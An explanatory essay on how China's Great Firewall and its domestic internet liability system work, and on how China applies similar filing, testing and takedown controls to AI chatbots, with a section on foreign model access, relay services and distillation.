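# China's Great Firewall as a Template for State Control of AI Models

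## How the Great Firewall works

The Great Firewall is China's system for blocking and slowing access to selected foreign websites and services at the national border. It operates alongside laws that make companies inside China answerable for what their users can read and post, so much of the overall system lies well away from the border. Many observers see this combination as the template for how China now controls AI models, under rules in force since August 2023.

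### The firewall and the Golden Shield

Writers often confuse the Great Firewall, which filters foreign news, with the Golden Shield Project, which belongs to China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, and has a different purpose. According to Garden Networks' *Breaking Through the "Golden Shield"* (2004), an early report on Chinese web filtering, the ministry started the project in 1998 with the stated aim of building a communication network and computer information system for the police. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes the result as a nationwide network meant to link surveillance equipment with the personal data in public records, on which the police later built a system for analysing intelligence.

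Accounts differ on how the Great Firewall relates to the Golden Shield. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) calls the firewall a major part of the Golden Shield, directed by the police ministry and in operation since 2003. The China Project's *Inside China's ever-evolving censorship apparatus* names a bureau of that ministry as the firewall's operator. Other accounts describe two separate systems. In these, the firewall is a gateway filter that serves the propaganda authorities, while the Golden Shield serves the police and monitors the internet within China. They identify the firewall's chief builder as Fang Binxing, a computer scientist at the national centre for network emergencies. Some accounts also say the firewall passed to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in 2013. Chinese officials rarely acknowledge that the filter exists, so it is hard to establish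 from outside who runs it.

The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) describes the CAC as China's central internet regulator and censor, and traces it to an organisation the government created in 2011 to tighten its management of the internet. The CAC answers to a Communist Party body under Xi Jinping. That body began in 2014 as a "leading group" and became a full commission in March 2018. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* predicted that the change would remove bureaucratic obstacles to its work. The CAC is now also the lead regulator of generative AI.

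### One request at the border

When a student in Beijing types hrw.org, the address of Human Rights Watch, into a browser, the browser first needs the numerical address of the machine that holds the site. It sends a query to a resolver, a server that looks up such addresses in a directory system called DNS. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024), a twenty-month measurement of the firewall, explains that equipment on the networks at the border detects the forbidden name and returns a forged reply with a false address. The genuine reply still travels back, but the filter is usually closer to the student than the resolver is, so the forgery arrives first and the browser goes to the wrong address.

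If the student already has the right address, perhaps stored on the computer, the firewall can use a cruder method in which routers discard traffic bound for a blocked address. Hoang and colleagues list this method in their conference slides. It can also block many unrelated sites that share the address.

If the address is not on that list, the browser opens a connection and sends the name of the site. If the page is unencrypted (HTTP), the filter can read everything and search it for forbidden site names and keywords. If the page is encrypted (HTTPS), the content is hidden, but the site's name is normally still readable in the opening message. When the filter finds a match, it sends three forged packets to the student's computer and to the website, each with a signal that ends the connection. The student sees an error message much like the one an ordinary network fault would produce.

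Earlier studies found that after the firewall blocks a connection, it keeps interrupting traffic between the same two machines for about 90 seconds, so retrying immediately does not help. In *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus*, Hoang and Feamster (2024) observed the firewall silently dropping all traffic for up to 350 seconds for some domain names. The firewall also looks for servers that people use to bypass it by connecting to suspected machines and checking how they respond.

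Researchers can measure much of this from abroad because the filter also reacts to traffic entering the country. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021) describes a project that tested an average of 411 million domain names a day for nine months and found 311,000 that triggered false address replies. Between February 2022 and September 2023, Hoang and colleagues tested just over a billion names against the other two filters. They found 943,000 blocked domains on the unencrypted web and 55,000 on the encrypted web. The second number is probably smaller because inspecting encrypted connections takes more work, and the censors seem to reserve it for the sites they care about most.

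These lists only partly overlap, so users can still reach some blocked sites. Hoang and Feamster give the example of geti2p.net, the site of an anonymity tool, which a user could reach by storing the correct address and requiring an encrypted connection. Overly broad rules also blocked more than 41,000 harmless sites before the operators corrected them. For example, a rule against any name ending in "torproject.org", the home of the Tor anonymity network, also blocked mentorproject.org.

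*A Wall Behind A Wall* documents a filter in Henan province, separate from the national firewall, that inspects only traffic leaving the province. Between November 2023 and March 2025, it blocked a cumulative 4.2 million domains. Its blocklist was more aggressive than the national one and changed more often.

### Websites inside the country

A border filter can do little about a post on a Chinese website, because the post never crosses the border. It also works poorly for filtering by content, because an encrypted connection reveals little beyond the name of the site. Inside the country, the state relies on law and on the companies that can see what their users write.

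The basic text is a decree of the State Council, China's cabinet, from September 2000, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000). Under Article 4 a commercial website needs a licence, and a non-commercial one must file its details with the telecommunications authorities (regulators later used the same word, filing, for AI services). News, publishing, education and medical sites need approval from the relevant ministry first. Article 15 then sets out what a provider may not "produce, reproduce, distribute or disseminate":

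1. content that opposes the basic principles of the Constitution;
2. content that endangers national security, leaks state secrets, subverts state power or damages national unity;
3. content that harms the nation's honour and interests;
4. incitement to ethnic hatred or discrimination;
5. content that undermines state policy on religion, or spreads heresy and superstition;
6. rumours, and content that disturbs social order or stability;
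7. obscenity, gambling, violence, horror and incitement to crime;
8. insults, slander and violations of other people's rights;
9. anything else that laws or regulations prohibit.

Article 15 prohibits disseminating forbidden content as well as producing it. A site that carries a user's post is disseminating it, so the prohibition applies to the company as well as the author. Under Article 16, a provider that discovers clearly forbidden content must stop its spread at once, keep the records and report it to the authorities. In serious cases, a commercial provider that fails to do so loses its licence, and a non-commercial site has to close.

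Under this system of company liability, the state punishes a company for forbidden content on its service, so the company censors in advance. The list of forbidden content is vague, which adds to the pressure. Nobody can say exactly where harm to the nation's honour begins, and a company risks its business if it deletes too little but loses only some traffic if it deletes too much. According to Chen and Yang, domestic news outlets censor themselves while editing or follow orders from the Party's Propaganda Department, and the social platforms Weibo and WeChat run keyword filters and delete posts afterwards. The political scientist Margaret Roberts notes in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020) that search engines leave out some results.

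Licensing works through companies in the same way. Hoang and Feamster rented measurement machines in the Chinese data centres of two large cloud providers, Aliyun and QCloud. Both providers intercepted requests for sites without a government registration and sent the visitor to a warning page. Aliyun did this for 7.8 million domains and QCloud for 6.8 million, many times the number on any list the researchers found at the border. Hoang and Feamster say that this is not the Great Firewall and that the sites need not be sensitive, but it shows how much enforcement private firms carry out for the state.

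In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since adopting it in 2016, effective 1 January 2026. CISTEC's *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), a Japanese briefing, reports that the amendments make penalties much heavier, cover more conduct abroad, and add language on supporting AI and supervising its risks.

### Why a leaky wall holds

Getting past the firewall is not especially difficult. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server abroad. When Chen and Yang began their research in 2015, more than a dozen VPNs were available in China, at prices ranging from free to 25 dollars a month. Yet they cite an estimate that only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one, and other estimates range from 1 to 8 percent. The authorities could disrupt VPNs far more than they do. They tend to disrupt the cheaper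 ones at sensitive times, such as the legislature's annual session, and otherwise leave many alone, presumably because businesses depend on them.

Roberts has the best-known explanation of why so few people bother. In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), an interview about her book *Censored*, she distinguishes censorship by fear, which punishes people for what they say, from "friction" and "flooding". Friction makes information inconvenient to reach, through blocked or slow sites, deleted posts and rearranged search results. Flooding buries it under distracting material. A government can use fear against a small number of journalists and activists, but it cannot credibly threaten hundreds of millions of users, and people who notice censorship learn that there is something to look for. Most users are impatient, so a small inconvenience is enough to send them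 elsewhere.

APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that Roberts compares this friction to a tax on information. The people who get around the firewall are mostly under 35, educated, able to read English and interested in international politics, which makes them the people the Party would most want to watch. The friction stops working when people suddenly have a strong reason to overcome it. VPN downloads jumped after the chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015, and also when the government blocked Instagram in September 2014 during protests in Hong Kong. Many of the Instagram users had come for entertainment, but once past the firewall they also read banned political material.

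Chen and Yang tested whether inconvenience alone keeps people from reading blocked news. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities, set aside 331 who already used circumvention tools, and randomly assigned two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 to receive a fast, premium tool free for 18 months. In a separate random draw, they assigned two-thirds of the 1,476 to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news. These students first received newsletters describing blocked outlets, then took four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

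Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55 percent of the students given the tool without encouragement activated it, while 86 percent of those who won a subscription to a Chinese video service in the same period activated theirs within a week. Fewer than 5 percent of the tool's active users regularly visited foreign news sites. Fear does not seem to be the reason, since most participants were willing to browse pornography through a tool they knew logged their activity.

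The encouragement raised activation by 14 percentage points, and during the quizzes students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) quotes Yang's conclusion: "We need to tell people where to look." His results suggest that telling people is not enough, since the newsletters did that and had almost no effect on reading, and it took a small payment to get students to try the product.

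Students who did read foreign news came to know more about censored events and became more pessimistic about the economy. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the published results, reports that their trust in the government was 21.3 percent lower than that of unexposed students. They were also more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to protest. About 23 percent paid to keep the tool. This is weaker evidence of demand for news than it seems, because nearly 21 percent of students given only access also planned to renew. Hardly any of that group read foreign news, so they evidently wanted the tool for Google and entertainment.

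Knowledge spread slowly among students. A student whose roommate followed a censored story was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang (2019) calculate from this that the system could survive a large increase in free access, since most people would not use it to read the news. But in their model, if every student were encouraged to read the news, enough of them would do so to inform the whole student body.

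The experiment has limits. Most participants attended one elite university, and about a quarter had dropped out by the final survey. Chen and Yang also excluded existing users, who had shown the most demand and made up 22 percent of those recruited at the elite university, so the low demand they found is only that of the remaining students. Still, this is the group that matters for mass censorship. The result fits Roberts's account and adds that years behind the firewall leave people with little idea of what they are missing, so they do not look for it even when they have access.

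### What a language model is

These controls apply to documents stored at an address. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it has no stock of pages to block or delete. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of numbers called parameters or weights. The model's knowledge is spread across those numbers. If the training data lack a subject, or present it from one side, the model's answers tend to reflect that.

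Further training then shapes how the model responds. The developer supplies examples of good answers, or has people or other software rate the model's attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. A model learns to be polite this way, and it can also learn to give an approved account of an event or to decline to answer a question, which is called a refusal.

A company that runs a chatbot can also put filters around the model. These separate programs check the user's question before the model receives it, or the answer before the user reads it, and can replace an answer that the model was able to give. Users often find it hard to tell whether a missing answer is due to the data, the later training or a filter.

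Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and offer access only through a website, an app or a paid programming interface. A border filter can block such a service much as it blocks a newspaper, and a regulator can hold its operator liable. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download such an open-weight model, run it privately without the developer's filters, and train it further to change what it refuses. Behavior the developer trained into the weights remains until someone trains it out.

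## China's rules for its own AI models, and two readings of them

China controls chatbots mainly through the companies that offer them. The CAC and six other agencies issued the basic rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

### What the Interim Measures require

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model, and a bank can use one internally, without following the Measures.

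Article 4 requires AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism and harmony. The article bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity and social stability, or promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred. It also bans violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Other clauses, on discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and transparency, would look familiar in many countries.

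Article 7 covers training. Developers must use lawfully sourced data and foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products are built), respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. They must also take effective steps to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their data, though the Measures do not define objectivity.

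Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and report it to the authorities. Websites have a similar duty, but a model can generate the same content again after an answer is deleted, so the provider must also correct the model through further training. The provider must warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, and keep the records.

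Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, but only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, that category includes nearly every public chatbot.

AI providers face stricter liability than websites that carry other people's posts. Under Article 9, a provider is responsible as the producer of the content, so it cannot blame an author.

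### One chatbot's route to release

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has built a chatbot on its own model. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out what happens next:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, including a description of its training data, its rules for the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
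3. It assesses the model's safety, writes a report and sets up test accounts for officials.
4. It submits all of this to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company adjusts it and submits again. If it passes, the office sends the case to the national CAC.
6. The national CAC carries out its own review of the documents and the technology, then issues a filing number or sends the company back to file again.

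The CAC then publishes the number, and the company must display it with the model's name. Officials receive some test accounts with the company's moderation filters on and others with them off, so they can see what the model itself generates and how much the filters block.

Article 17 does not mention any such approval. It refers to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days of launching a service. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, found that regulators had added a second, much more demanding procedure. It could involve several rounds of official testing and retraining. One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but some may repeat this process for a long time.

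Scholars disagree about whether this process is closer to registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the process as closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. The Guangzhou guide and the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. Officials test the product before its public release and can keep it off the market.

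Registration is a lighter process for applications that directly call an already filed model, such as a travel app with another company's chatbot inside it. The local CAC office handles the case, and the Guangzhou guide does not require a security assessment report. The authorities can therefore concentrate their checks on the underlying models.

Filings and registrations have grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) cites a Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) figure of 64 services filed by December 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* puts the total at 302 by the end of 2024, along with 105 registered applications. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registrations are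 now growing faster than filings, with 224 registrations and 133 filings in September and October. The CAC publishes only successes, so these figures don't include how many companies gave up or how long the others waited.

### What a model has to pass

The Measures do not explain how to assess whether a chatbot upholds socialist values. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, provided that detail in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration,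 so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it.

Both documents list 31 risks. Eight come under socialist values and repeat Article 4's political and moral prohibitions. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The Guangzhou company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must contain none of the risks.

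A separate test measures refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and testers draw at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those drawn. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300, or 5 percent.

These answerable questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 on each subject. To pass, a company therefore has to train its chatbot to give acceptable answers rather than decline every political question, which is a more demanding form of control than blocking a page.

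The pass marks are also looser than they appear, because they apply to the whole sample, not to each risk. A bank of 500 forbidden questions can have as few as 20 on separatism and national unity, and a random draw of 300 would then include about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12 and still pass if it refused nearly everything else. Officials who run their own tests would presumably be stricter.

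Training data face similar checks. A developer must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". People then inspect at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and 96 percent of those items must be acceptable. Software also checks a tenth of the data, of which 98 percent must pass.

The 2025 requirements kept the 2024 output thresholds but dropped two other clauses. The first barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The second required any service built on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed. The ban on blocked information was the closest link between the border filter and the content of a model. Its removal may matter little in practice, since developers must still filter out illegal content and Article 7 still requires lawful sources.

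Official checks continue after release. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on how often they responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

### Takedowns

In *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or those that produce illegal content. They cite the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, who was prosecuted over pornographic material that the service generated. The July 2026 rules on humanlike companions also require a security assessment for services that reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users.

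Much of the enforcement comes in campaigns. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reports that a national campaign begun in April 2025 had, by June, dealt with more than 3,500 violations involving AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content. TechNode (2025) reported that Shanghai's regulator alone had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). If the national and Shanghai regulators counted in the same way, most of the removed content came from Shanghai, where large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili are based.

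The CAC began another campaign on 30 April 2026, this time for four months. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors and distorted versions of classic literature among its targets, and says officials would also check whether models had completed their registration. A summary in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) says the campaign removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps.

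These totals are a poor measure of political censorship because the published figures do not separate political cases from others. The Shanghai campaign targeted unauthorized copies of people's faces and voices, and tools that undress people in photographs, which many governments would also want to remove.

### The rules as an extension of the Great Firewall

Critics compared the rules to the Great Firewall as soon as the CAC published a draft in April 2023. The technology news site Gizmodo wrote that "China's Great Firewall now encircles AI." Michael Caster of the free-expression group Article 19 told the site that the Party would use the rules for "the same function of censorship, surveillance, and information manipulation" as its earlier laws. He feared that chatbots would be unable to translate foreign articles or explain how to get around the firewall. Yaqiu Wang of Human Rights Watch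 thought the rules changed less than Caster suggested. She said officials could already punish a company for what its chatbot produced, and the new text gave them a convenient clause to cite.

China's rules for AI models closely resemble its rules for the internet. The CAC leads regulation of both, and the prohibitions in Article 4 largely follow the list of forbidden content from 2000. That list also applies directly, because Article 4 covers anything that existing laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

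The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation has a similar history. It appears in rules the CAC issued in 2018, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). The rules covered forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos and other services through which people could express opinions or organise. Before launching such a service, operators had to assess their own security and send a report to the CAC and the police. The assessment included how they verified users' identities, what records they kept, and how they would avoid losing control over social mobilisation.

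A chatbot fits this description awkwardly, since its users talk to a machine rather than to one another. The CAC applied the old category anyway, and its 2023 draft cited the 2018 rules by name. The final Measures refer only to "relevant state provisions", but they keep the category's wording.

### The rules as a compromise with growth

Other scholars focus more on what changed between the draft and the final text. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) shows how strict the CAC's first version was. It covered research and development as well as public services, and required generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer could guarantee this, because language models sometimes invent facts. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it or take similar steps to prevent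 a repeat. The draft also set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where existing laws had no penalty.

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and Singer and Sheehan report that Baidu and other technology companies lobbied quietly. The final text, issued three months later, exempted research and internal use. It replaced the requirement that output be true with a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it dropped the three-month deadline and the separate fines. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concluded that the exemption greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing their models. The final Measures also promise equal emphasis on development and security, and encourage work on chips, algorithms and shared training data.

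Singer and Sheehan argue that this retreat is part of a longer cycle, in which China's leaders loosen control when they believe the country is behind in technology and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the government spent heavily on AI and regulated little. Between 2020 and late 2022, confident in Chinese facial recognition and with the economy recovering, it cracked down on technology companies and wrote its first rules on algorithms. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, just after the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The CAC softened its draft in these conditions, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final Measures directly after the CAC.

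The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 began a fourth period, in which confidence is high but the economy is weak. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that the theory gives no clear prediction for this combination. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by requirements to label AI-generated content and by new rules for particular sectors, which suggests some tightening. But the three earlier periods are little evidence for a general pattern, and because technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together in all of them, it is hard to tell which of the two influenced policy.

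Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, so a slip about Taiwan or Tiananmen does not spread the way a viral post does. This is plausible, though users can make their answers public. Gizmodo reported that people in China were sharing their ChatGPT exchanges on WeChat in early 2023, when ChatGPT was blocked there.

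Those who see the rules as an extension of the firewall can reply that the government made concessions on everything except politics. The revised rules kept the bans on subversion, separatism and harm to national unity, as well as the requirement about socialist values. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes information control as "a central goal" of China's three main AI regulations up to that point, including the draft. Singer and Sheehan themselves say that the CAC kept control of content policy while the planning agency gained influence elsewhere. They also note that censorship had sheltered Chinese internet companies from Western competitors, so the firewall served growth too.

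This reply seems right about content, but it does not explain why the burden on developers changed so much in three months. The cycle explains that change better. The political prohibitions have stayed nearly fixed since 2000, while the government adjusts how much work and risk companies must take on to enforce them.

No official text appears to name the Great Firewall as a template for China's AI rules, and the Interim Measures, their draft, the 2018 rules and TC260's test document do not mention it. The comparison comes from outside observers, and it fits China's domestic internet controls much better than its border filter. Apart from Article 20, which covers services from abroad, the Measures rely on filing, liability and inspection, the methods China already used for its own websites.

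The filing goes further than a website licence because officials question the chatbot themselves before its public release, and they can require the company to retrain it until they are satisfied with its answers.

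## Who keeps foreign AI models out of China

A person in Shanghai cannot simply sign up for ChatGPT or Claude, the chatbots made by the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. People who see China's AI rules as an extension of the Great Firewall consider this the clearest sign. Others object that American companies refuse to serve China, and that the US government restricts their models too. Both sets of barriers are real, and one way to weigh them is to ask what would happen if either country removed its own.

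### The Chinese barriers

China blocks Western chatbots, as Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports. The legal basis is Article 20 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, which covers services provided from outside the mainland. If such a service does not comply with Chinese law, including the Measures, the CAC must notify the "relevant organs", which then take "technical measures and other necessary measures". Article 20 does not specify the organs or the measures, but blocking the service at the border is the obvious one. Article 20 formalized an existing practice, since China was already blocking ChatGPT in early 2023, months before the Measures took effect.

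The article applies to the service, not its users. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023), a legal commentary, notes that the Measures do not expressly forbid Chinese companies or consumers to use a foreign model. The Measures also give regulators no power to audit a provider abroad. Regulators can only press it to comply by threatening to cut off access, which matters little to a company that does not want Chinese customers.

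The Measures do not reserve filing for Chinese companies, so a foreign developer could try to comply. Article 23 also allows foreign investment in generative AI, subject to the general laws on foreign investment. But the developer would have to pass the same tests as everyone else, which require acceptable answers about China's political system and history. Under Article 19 it would also have to explain the sources of its training data, its labelling rules and its algorithms whenever inspectors asked. In June 2026 Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that foreign models had no fully compliant route into the country, and that Claude and GPT had no lawful agents on the mainland (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026).

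App stores are another checkpoint. In November 2026 Apple added a compliance page for mainland apps that offer AI-generated content or have features subject to a security assessment, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The page covers chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces. Developers must supply the information when they submit a new app, or by 31 January 2027 for existing apps. A developer that relies on another company's technology may have to attach an authorisation or usage agreement, which would presumably be hard to obtain for an American model. Apple's role is similar to that of Chinese cloud providers, which check whether a website has registered.

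### The American barriers

Even if Beijing unblocked these services, their owners would still turn Chinese users away. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially supports users in mainland China. One reason is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on a large scale, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026).

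Anthropic stepped up its efforts to block unauthorised access that summer, after reports that Ant Group, ByteDance and other Chinese companies had used overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs to get around its restrictions (Chang, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, 2026). A developer also found code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, designed to detect whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI lab. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it (The News International, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, 2026). Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July.

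The US government intervened more bluntly in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the return of the models to 1 July. Fable, a model for the general public, came back with new safeguards. A week later, Mythos, a model for cybersecurity specialists, was still open only to some "trusted" American organisations.

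This order is weaker evidence than it may seem that the United States keeps its models out of China, because it applied to every foreigner, lasted less than three weeks, and affected a service that mainland users already had no official access to. But the Trump administration was worried about misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence, and the order showed that the US government, like China's, can order a model withdrawn from the public.

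Either country's barrier would therefore be enough on its own. If OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed Chinese customers, China could still block any model that had not passed its tests. Beijing mainly requires public chatbots to give acceptable answers, which a retrained model could in principle do. The American restrictions instead depend on who the user is and how capable the model is, so retraining a model to change its answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen would not satisfy them.

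The US government has also begun to shut out Chinese models. In October 2026 it told federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing Washington of discrimination and of "overstretching the concept of national security". The complaint is awkward because China blocks American chatbots for its whole population, while the American order restricts only what those agencies use.

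### Relay services

Many people in China use American models anyway, through relay services, which resell access to foreign models that users there cannot reach directly. Markovic reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning, and that its count later passed 80,000. The servers were spread over hundreds of networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of the first 10,867.

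The number of servers does not show how many people use them. Team Cymru found more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to one cluster of 304 relays. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes, an average of roughly 3.5 gigabytes each. That is more than anyone could type, so programming tools that send large amounts of code, or automated queries, would explain it better than conversation. Some addresses may also be shared by a whole office. Jiang likewise describes the customers as developers who want American models because they are better at coding.

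For programmers, at least, the American companies' restrictions seem to matter as much as the Great Firewall. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told China Newsweek that developers turned to relays for their low prices and because the official services posed obstacles over accounts, payment, quotas and regional access. The Great Firewall could explain only the problems with regional access, and the American companies also restrict access by region.

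On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about relay services, citing leaks of private data, illicit trading in that data, and unauthorised transfers across the border. The ministry acknowledged that relays were convenient and cheaper and that some operators were legitimate, but said others passed off cheap models as expensive ones or planted malicious code on customers' devices. Liu's group independently tested more than 400 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code.

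The ministry's reported complaints do not include political content, which is surprising if China excludes foreign models mainly for censorship. Perhaps officials see little danger in a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug. Semafor notes that some officials already fear that too much regulation would leave China behind the United States. Those officials would have reason to tolerate access to foreign models that helps Chinese developers, much as the authorities have long tolerated VPNs.

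The authorities' tolerance of relay services has limits. In May 2026 a relay operator in Shanghai, known online as Guapi, announced that he was closing his service. He wrote that police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, that he was out on bail, and that he expected a conviction. Other operators shut down when they heard, according to China Newsweek, and some wholesalers began to require resellers to have an internet licence.

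Shao, the Shanghai lawyer, thinks that getting around a foreign platform's access controls could count as intrusion into a computer system under Chinese criminal law, and that a medium-sized operator could face three to seven years in prison. She adds that sending customers' code, contracts and conversations to servers abroad is an export of data, which above a certain scale requires a security assessment, a standard contract or certification.

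### Foreign models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is much harder to keep out. The firewall can block the website that offers the file, but once one copy is inside the country, people can duplicate it and run it on their own machines. Their questions and the model's answers never cross the border, so the firewall has no connection to interrupt. Even if the CAC could persuade the foreign developer to help, the developer could not withdraw or retrain those copies.

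The Measures cover only services offered to the public, so the duties begin when someone builds such a service on the model. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses the technology to provide a service, including through a programming interface, so it does not matter who trained the model. A Hangzhou start-up that built a public chatbot on a foreign open-weight model would have to file the chatbot. To pass the tests, it would probably have to train the model further or add filters. The foreign model itself no longer has to be filed, because the 2025 national standard dropped that requirement.

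The freedom to use foreign models privately mostly helps people with the skill and hardware to run them. It may also matter less than it once did. Most Chinese labs now publish open-weight models, as The News International notes, so developers in China have less need for foreign ones.

### Controls on what leaves China

Beijing has also started to control the flow of AI out of China. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. That summer the Commerce Ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials discussed limits on both closed and more open models, according to three people familiar with the meetings cited in The Straits Times. One of the three said officials also considered making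 the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

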